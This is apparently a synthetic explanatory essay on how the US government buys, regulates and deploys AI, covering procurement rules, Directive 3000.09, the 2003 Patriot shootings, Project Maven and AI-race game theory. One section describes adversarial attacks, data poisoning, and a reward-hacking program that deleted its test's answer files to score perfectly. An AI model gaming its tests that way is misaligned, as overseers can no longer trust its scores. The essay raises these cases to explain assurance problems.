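# How the United States government buys, regulates and uses AI, and the choice between deterrence and dependence on unsafe systems

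## The government as buyer, regulator and user of AI

The United States federal government buys artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private companies, regulates the companies that build them, and uses AI in the work of its own civil servants, analysts and soldiers. The stakes are highest in defence, because the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which an executive order of September 2025 also styles the Department of War) wants to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia, and a military system that fails can kill the people who rely on it. Since President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, agencies have written "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *What's In A Name* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the two terms mean the same thing for now.

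### One model, three roles

Suppose a company trains a large language model called Lantern. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast quantities of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Lantern is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that performs at or near the best level available at the time. The Army wants to use it to read patrol reports and answer officers' questions about them.

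As buyer, the government sets contract terms for what Lantern must do, what its maker must disclose and what happens if it falls short, and these terms can affect how the system is engineered. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the civilian government, adopted an AI clause in 2026 that requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Suppliers must also report within seven days any material change that worsens bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Lantern's maker would struggle to meet that reporting requirement without comparing every update with the previous version. Suppliers must also keep audit logs and may not train models on government data, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA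 Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs*. These rules give Lantern's maker a reason to run a separate edition for federal customers.

As regulator, the government tries to find out whether Lantern would help an amateur break into a power grid or design a pathogen. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A company that expects such a test will train Lantern to refuse dangerous requests and will leave a month free in its release schedule.

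The government also uses AI. A lieutenant planning a fuel convoy asks Lantern which of two bridges will bear the trucks. She needs the answer in seconds, over a poor radio link, with the source report attached. If enough officers want the same features, the company builds them. Use also spreads by habit. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reported that more than 70 percent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, already used language models by September 2026. Once the lieutenant stops phoning the engineers to check Lantern's answers, the Army depends on it, whether or not anyone decided it should.

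The government's roles as buyer, regulator and user of AI conflict. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that Trump signed a national security memorandum three days after the order on model reviews. The memorandum directs the FBI and other agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies so that agency staff get the newest models sooner. Officials who want to use Lantern next month have little reason to welcome a test that might keep them from getting it.

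The government's testers depend on the company whose model they are testing. Only the company has the model and its training records, and it employs most of the people who understand the model. The review is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the questions can stop answering. The Commerce Department body that tests frontier models was formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Associated Press also notes that for cars, federal staff run the crash tests themselves, publish the data and set national standards.

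The government's buying power makes up for some of this weakness. FedScoop reported that GSA reserves the right to run its own automated tests on a model it buys and to suspend the model at any time. But purchasing gives the government no leverage over companies that do not sell to it, and an agency that depends on Lantern will hesitate to suspend it.

A supplier's own rules can also restrict how the government uses AI. Many developers have a usage policy, a contractual list of what customers may not do with the model, and Lantern's might forbid using it to choose targets. Officials can respond with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the usage policy forbids. GSA's draft terms of March 2026 included an irrevocable licence of that kind, according to ExecutiveGov. The Pentagon and the developer Anthropic clashed over usage limits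 the same year. In *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution compared a developer with a veto to the maker of one F-35 component who demands a say in how the aircraft is used in combat. Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford, agreed that companies should not set military strategy, but objected to a government threatening a company's existence over its values.

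### The legal instruments

Officials act on AI through five main instruments, which run in descending order of legal force. A lower one cannot override a higher one.

| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses against a veto | Months to years | Everyone within its terms, companies included |
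| Executive order | The president; Congress or the courts can also undo many orders | Weeks to draft, a day to revoke | Mainly federal agencies |
| OMB memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Days to months | Federal agencies, with exemptions |
| Department directive | The head of the department or a deputy | Usually months, days if the head insists | The department's own staff and units |
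| Contract clause | The agency and the supplier together | Days to months | The two parties |

Congress sets much of its defence policy in one yearly statute, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The government would in practice need a statute to force a private company to submit Lantern for testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Trump's June order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler therefore introduced a bill in November 2026 to require review by the National Security Agency. The change of name is also limited, because the president can alter the words on agency letterheads but only Congress can alter the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, Arnold & Porter note.

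An executive order is a written instruction from the president. It has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Judges often test whether an order has that basis using a framework Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, under which presidential power is strongest where Congress has authorized the act, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where Congress has opposed it. A later president can generally revoke the order unilaterally.

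Congress can also respond to an executive order, though more slowly. If the order rests on power that Congress delegated, legislators can amend the underlying statute, refuse to fund the order, or write its substance into law so that no later president can revoke it alone. Congress can do much less if the order rests on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Presidents also issue national security memoranda, which can carry the same force as executive orders and may stay classified for decades.

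An OMB memorandum turns a statute or an order into binding instructions for agencies. Congress gives OMB duties by statute, but the office serves the president, and the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* warns that OMB may use its discretion in ways Congress did not intend. Memoranda can be short-lived. The White House list shows one pausing federal grants and loans, dated 27 January 2025, and its rescission, dated 29 January.

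The main memorandum on buying AI is steadier, but it leaves a large gap. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued by OMB's director, replaced the previous administration's version and applies only to solicitations and contract renewals at least 180 days after its release. It exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes weapons, intelligence work and the command of military forces. The memorandum therefore covers Lantern in a personnel office but not as part of a brigade's command system.

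For those military uses, the department's own directives matter more. The Secretary of Defense can issue, waive or cancel a directive without a vote in Congress. A directive binds everyone from contracting staff to commanders, but it does not bind Lantern's maker. Agencies must normally give the public notice and a chance to comment before they issue a regulation with the force of law (Congressional Research Service, 2021), but the department can issue a directive without doing so.

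The contract clause ranks lowest of the four instruments below statute, but it reaches the supplier most directly. One policy took fifteen months to get from presidential order to contract clause. In July 2025 Trump ordered that language models bought by agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral, and OMB issued a memorandum on this that December. The Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent out template clauses on 20 October 2026 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’*). The template gives a supplier 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

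It also allowed agencies to soften the policy. Pentagon units may tailor the template to the purchase. FedScoop found that, after criticism from industry, GSA removed nearly all mention of "unbiased AI principles" from its final clause and kept the milder duty to make reasonable efforts.

### How an agency buys software

Procurement is how public bodies choose suppliers, set contract terms and pay for goods and services. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and the Pentagon adds its own supplement. In Lantern's case, the Army would state its requirement, study the market and publish a solicitation. Companies would send proposals, officials would score them against published criteria, and a contracting officer would sign the award. A losing bidder could protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, which has 100 days to decide. These steps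 protect competition and public money, but they can take a year or more, and by then a newer model may have overtaken Lantern.

An agency that needs to act quickly can depart from the standard text through a class deviation, which covers a whole category of contracts. GSA introduced its AI clause this way, so contracting officers could use it before any formal rulemaking.

Vought also warned agencies about vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs a customer more than staying. The Army would be locked in if its data formats, staff training and daily routines all came to fit only Lantern. Vought told agencies to check for this risk before signing a contract, and to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use.

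An "other transaction" agreement is a more flexible option, a binding agreement outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and many of the statutes behind it. Congress gave NASA the power to make these agreements in 1958 and later extended it to the Pentagon, which uses it mostly for research and prototypes. The parties negotiate intellectual property, accounting and milestones almost from scratch, which attracts companies that have never sold to the military. If the Pentagon chose the prototype's maker competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to production without a second competition. Lantern could be in trials within a few months. The drawbacks are that losing bidders have fewer grounds for protest and the government gets only the protections its negotiators think to ask for.

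By either route, Lantern can run on a government network only after a senior official signs an authority to operate, which formally accepts the security risk. Assessors look at who can log in, how the system encrypts data, what it records and how it would recover from a break-in. A government-wide programme, FedRAMP, lets agencies reuse one another's assessments of cloud services, and the Pentagon adds stricter levels of its own for sensitive and secret information. The work can again take months.

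Test and evaluation checks, before and after fielding, whether a system works as intended under realistic conditions. For Lantern, that includes whether it correctly predicts which bridge will hold, which an authority to operate does not show. The aim is assurance, or justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will behave as required. The Pentagon's established methods relied on exhaustive checks before fielding. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), a paper the Bipartisan Policy Center wrote with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that these methods suit machine learning badly. A system that has learned from data has too many possible outputs to test them all.

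### Deterrence and unsafe technology

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from acting by making it believe that it would lose more than it would gain. It depends on the capability to defeat or punish an attack, the will to use that capability, and the adversary's beliefs about both. Putting Lantern in every headquarters does not deter a rival whose generals have never heard of it or think that the army's commanders would not dare to act on its advice. A rival may also hold back for years because it wrongly believes that a system works. Both sides probably find AI harder to judge than older weapons, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not how reliable its software is.

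In this choice, a technology counts as unsafe if it is brittle, vulnerable to attack, or prone to errors or behaviour its makers did not intend. *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives early examples of each.

An error is a wrong output in ordinary conditions, as when Lantern misreads a bridge's weight limit. Errors do more damage when a system acts quickly. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital Group made 4 million erroneous trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $460 million.

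A brittle system performs well in the conditions it was built for but fails when they change. Lantern, for example, might judge bridges correctly from dry-season reports but misjudge them after a flood. Armies are especially vulnerable to this problem because they cannot rehearse a real war, and CNAS warned that they might discover such a flaw only in combat.

A system is vulnerable to attack if an enemy can deliberately make it fail. Researchers put a few small stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a speed limit sign. Attackers who don't have a copy of a system can watch how it responds, build an imitation, find inputs that fool the imitation and try them on the original. They can also corrupt the data a system learns from, which is called poisoning.

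Unintended behaviour is harder to foresee. In reward hacking, a system meets the literal terms of its goal without doing what its designers intended. One program in a boat-racing game kept circling through targets that reappeared, because that earned more points than finishing the race. Another deleted the files that held the correct answers to its own test and received a perfect score. The score was therefore not evidence that the program could do the task, which is a problem for anyone who relies on testing. These programs were much simpler than the frontier models that agencies now buy, but the problem has continued. In November 2026 the Associated Press wrote of mounting reports about out-of-control AI agents.

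A technically sound system can still cause an accident if its operator misunderstands it. CNAS classified the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as this kind of accident. The Bipartisan Policy Center found mixed evidence on whether people tend to trust machines too much or too little.

The government therefore has to decide how much evidence to demand before it relies on a system, a choice that theorists have modelled formally since 2013. The Army could hold Lantern back until it has passed every test, but a rival with a comparable system may meanwhile plan faster, see more and conclude that this is the time to act. If the Army fields Lantern at once, officers will arrange their work around it and lose the skills it replaced, and it may then fail in the first week of a war. CNAS expected governments to accept the second risk, much as they had kept using computers they knew could be hacked.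 In 2020 the Bipartisan Policy Center advised defence and intelligence agencies to use machine learning only where safety was not at stake, such as in office administration, until it became far more reliable. Langlotz and colleagues note that by March 2026 AI had helped the Pentagon capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

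## First rules and first purchases, 2012 to 2021

The Patriot is an air and missile defence system that the US Army has fielded since the early 1980s. Its radar tracks objects, its computer sorts them into aircraft, ballistic missiles and other threats, and a crew in a control van oversees the launch of interceptors. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, and in 2017 it began a project that brought in AI from companies outside the arms industry.

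### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot crews can choose between a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this logic was too brittle for the crowded airspace at lower altitudes. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the interception, and the Army came to place great faith in it.

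On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's display had shown the Patriot crew an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew challenged it through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft answers a radio signal with a code, and got no reply.

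The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the RAF inquiry's findings. The Patriot battery's computer used criteria for anti-radiation missiles that covered the many types available worldwide, when they should have covered only those Iraq might fire, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit showed no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

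The crew had about a minute to decide, and instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but either would have left the crew little time to question the system or call anyone.

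After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before each shot. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April the system showed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

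US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, gave a different account of the last step, finding that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Operators at two batteries and at the centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and each report made the other operators more confident. If the same interference had misled both batteries, their agreement was very weak evidence that the target was a missile. In both accounts, the missiles were launched only after a person gave an order, but Hawley's says the officer did not realize what his order would do, while Central Command's says he knew but was wrong about the target.

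This record looks better or worse depending on what one counts. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, pointed to 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 batteries, which together gave Patriot perhaps millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very rare error would eventually kill someone. The board also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected and none of the missiles caused damage.

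Peacetime testing had revealed these errors, though it often misses rare ones. The board noted that the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Hawley found that operational tests had also shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that this warning never reached operator training or procedures. Testers assumed that crews would catch the computer's mistakes and did not check whether they could.

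Crews were poorly prepared to do so. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had declined. The Army's board of inquiry criticized rote drills and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Inexperienced soldiers often held key posts. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence base at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

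Hawley diagnosed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. He traced it to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. As Patriot gained functions, its operators had gone from running the weapon to supervising it, but nobody had redesigned their job to match. Consistent with this, Central Command found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command disciplined nobody over either shooting, though an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted.

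The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support them. The Army tried some of this in an operational test for which a unit trained in 2005 and 2006. Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent", and an Army evaluation concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software mostly did not address these problems. Hawley had warned against automatic mode since before 1992 and so had a stake in this account, but the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the training.

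### Directive 3000.09

Like Patriot, the Navy's Aegis and Phalanx systems could select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). The Department of Defense set general rules for such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and revised them in the directive's 2023 version.

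The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under the 2023 version, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A homing missile that locks on after launch can still be semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will detect only the chosen target.

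An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs senior approval twice. The first review comes before formal development, when early design work ends and the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. The second comes before fielding, which means any operational use outside tests and exercises. Under the 2023 version, the reviewers must verify the following.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
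|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
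| Control | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator; the plan for its use accounts for risks to non-targets | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
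| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes the likelihood and consequences of failure | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor for changes in data, use or surroundings |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

If the weapon uses AI, reviewers must also check it against the Pentagon's AI ethical principles. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings change substantially.

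The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment, and supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The 2012 version barred these defensive systems from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version limits them to "materiel" targets and extends the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, mines or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

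A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify for the exemption for local defence. The directive would still require realistic testing, clear displays and trained operators, all relevant to what went wrong in 2003, but the three senior officials would not have to confirm that these requirements had been met. Lantern, the hypothetical language model that reads patrol reports, is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it. If the Army built Lantern into a weapon to rank potential targets, the weapon could still count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the target, even if the operator always accepted Lantern's first suggestion.

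The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception from the waiver clause, but another paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of all such weapons.

Neither version of the directive defines its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who understands a weapon, decides where and when to switch it on, and then leaves it alone might satisfy it. The directive also does not specify how long an operator must have to decide or what information she must see. This flexibility is useful because a ship facing thirty missiles and a drone hunting one vehicle need different arrangements, but it leaves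 reviewers with no minimum to enforce. The Tornado's attackers had legal authority to hold fire and perhaps a minute to use it, and the phrase does not settle whether that counted as an appropriate level of judgment.

The 2023 revision also required testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons would work as anticipated, whereas the 2012 version had required them to "ensure" it. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as avoiding risk by never engaging targets. The new wording is more honest, since no test programme can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave, but it lets officials who want the weapon to work decide what level is acceptable.

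Observers mostly agreed that little else of substance had changed. The Pentagon's own news service reported that the core of the policy was the same (Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the longer text, with its flowchart and a new working group to guide programme offices, had turned a vague process into one people could follow, without adding major limits on what they could build. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about process but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

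### Project Maven and Google's withdrawal

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. He wanted software that would find objects such as vehicles and people in the footage and mark them for an analyst. The software did not fire weapons, so the directive's senior review did not apply to it.

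The project team looked to industry for algorithms instead of building them all in government laboratories, and had early versions in use against Islamic State by the end of the year. Google supplied some of the technology as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the Pentagon contract. Press accounts put the initial value of Google's work at between $9 million and $15 million, a small sum for both Google and the Pentagon, with hopes of much more to follow.

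In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in the work. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Google's managers answered that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive purposes. The protesters found this distinction unconvincing, because a system that finds a vehicle for an analyst also helps whoever decides to strike it.

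In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. It kept the weapons pledge until February 2025.

The Pentagon continued to use commercial suppliers. Other companies carried on the work, and Maven later grew into a system that commanders used in operations. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed the project, argued in 2019 that the department needed to be more open with companies and their staff about what it was trying to do. He also thought it was better to have had the dispute at that stage than on the verge of a war. Google had finished its contract term, and the Pentagon had time to replace it while few units relied on the system. A supplier that left in the middle of a campaign, after officers had built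 their routines around its software, could do far more harm. Being more open with companies and their staff would not remove that risk, because a company can still change its mind for its own reasons.

### The ethical principles of 2020

The quarrel gave the Pentagon a reason to state publicly what it would and would not do with AI. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group with many members from technology companies and universities, proposed a set of principles after more than a year of consultation, and the secretary of defense adopted five in February 2020. They now stand in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. AI should be:

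- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and design.
- **Reliable:** each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it within those uses throughout its life.
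- **Governable:** staff can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

Much again depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The reliability principle is harder to meet than it looks, though it suits Maven's software better than Lantern because an engineer can define the task of finding trucks in drone footage and measure how often the software succeeds. A general-purpose language model can draft a letter, summarize an interrogation and suggest a route, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Traceability is also hard for a buyer to secure when the supplier treats its training data and methods as trade secrets.

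### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work was vice chair. The commissioners warned in their final report, published in March 2021, that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an era of AI and that China could overtake it. They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

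They argued for adopting AI quickly because people working without it could not respond in time to an enemy that used it to find targets, guide swarms of drones or break into networks. Waiting, they argued, would be more dangerous than adopting imperfect systems. They opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they did not expect Russia or China to comply and saw no reliable way to check. But they wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

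The same commissioners devoted a chapter to "justified confidence" in AI. They argued that commanders would refuse to use systems that failed often or behaved unpredictably, and that Congress would refuse to pay for them, so they treated testing more as a condition of adoption than a brake on it. They asked the Pentagon to build better methods and facilities for testing and evaluating AI, and to keep testing systems after fielding them, as software and surroundings changed. They also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, to develop standards and tools for judging whether AI was trustworthy.

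This programme is coherent if testing can improve as quickly as adoption. The commissioners set a date for adoption but could not say when the technical problem of testing systems that learn would be solved. Patriot also gives reason for caution, because its testers found the fault in time and the Army fielded the system without fixing it. The commissioners' argument could still be right, but it was not disinterested, since several of them came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which stood to sell more if the Pentagon took the advice.

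### What was binding

Directive 3000.09 had the most force of these measures. Pentagon staff and commanders had to follow it, and three officials could stop a weapon by refusing approval. Yet a 2019 study by the Congressional Research Service found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review, and a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems when Human Rights Watch and other groups asked in 2023. Developers may have avoided designs that would trigger the review, the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted to build, or reviews may have taken place in secret. Outsiders cannot tell from this evidence whether the directive constrained developers.

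The ethical principles were department policy from 2020, but they were so general that a breach was hard to show. There was no procedure for applying them until 2023, when the revised directive required reviewers to check AI weapons against them. Weapons exempt from senior review are also exempt from this check. The Defense Science Board and the AI commission could only make recommendations, and the commission's took effect only where Congress or an agency acted on them.

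Google had no duty to accept another Maven contract, and the Pentagon had no say over the principles that Google then wrote for itself. The company's only obligation came from its existing contract and ended when that contract expired. A defense secretary could revoke the directive with a signature, which is why later proposals sought to write it into law.

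## Theories of competition with unreliable technology, 2013 to 2025

A government may field a system it does not trust because it expects a rival to field one first. The simplest account of this choice is the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Suppose two rival armies each have an untested model like Lantern. If both rush it into service, neither gets ahead and both suffer its failures. But rushing gives an army an advantage if its rival tests, and keeps it from falling behind if its rival rushes. Both therefore rush, although both would be better off if both tested.

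*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, and then disputes it. It argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes rivals more likely to race, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look. If failures do enough harm, an army is better off testing even while its rival rushes, and the dilemma disappears. The case for rushing therefore depends on the size of the risk, which people can leave unstated in the simple version of the dilemma.

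### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models the safety risk in a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a weak team can beat a strong one by skipping them.

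The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because nobody uses their systems. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum, μ, is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by taking fewer precautions.

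Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case to follow is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e, so the team expects to gain ε × s × e/μ. In return, it is ε likelier to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

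s = μ / (e × n)

and when μ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero.

A team that knows only its own capability is careful if it is strong and takes risks if it is weak. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows. The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to races in which μ = 2.

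| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises with how much the teams know, a result the paper describes as surprising. Teams that know how they compare with their rivals can tell when cutting corners will give them an advantage.

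There are exceptions. Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, skill importance μ = 0.5 and enmity e = 0.25, the chance of disaster is 73 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if all capabilities are public. Extra teams can also make a race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the weak teams that take risks are then less likely to win.

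Taken literally, the result on knowledge implies that states should not publish test scores or let inspectors compare national programmes. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The result also depends on the rule that the slightest lead wins outright. If a small lead only improves a state's odds, public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge, because states that learn they are far apart compete less fiercely.

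Military purchasing differs from this race in other ways. An army fields many systems over many years, with no single point at which it wins, and when a Patriot battery shoots down a friendly jet, the enemy is unharmed. The model is more useful for showing that the pressure to skip tests will be greatest when moving fast gives a large advantage and losing to the rival would do serious harm.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race and deploy early however large the catastrophe is. A shared danger gives a state a reason to hold back only if holding back makes the disaster less likely. A state that is sure its rival will deploy anyway may see little to gain from restraint.

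### When a lead or a safety improvement fails to help

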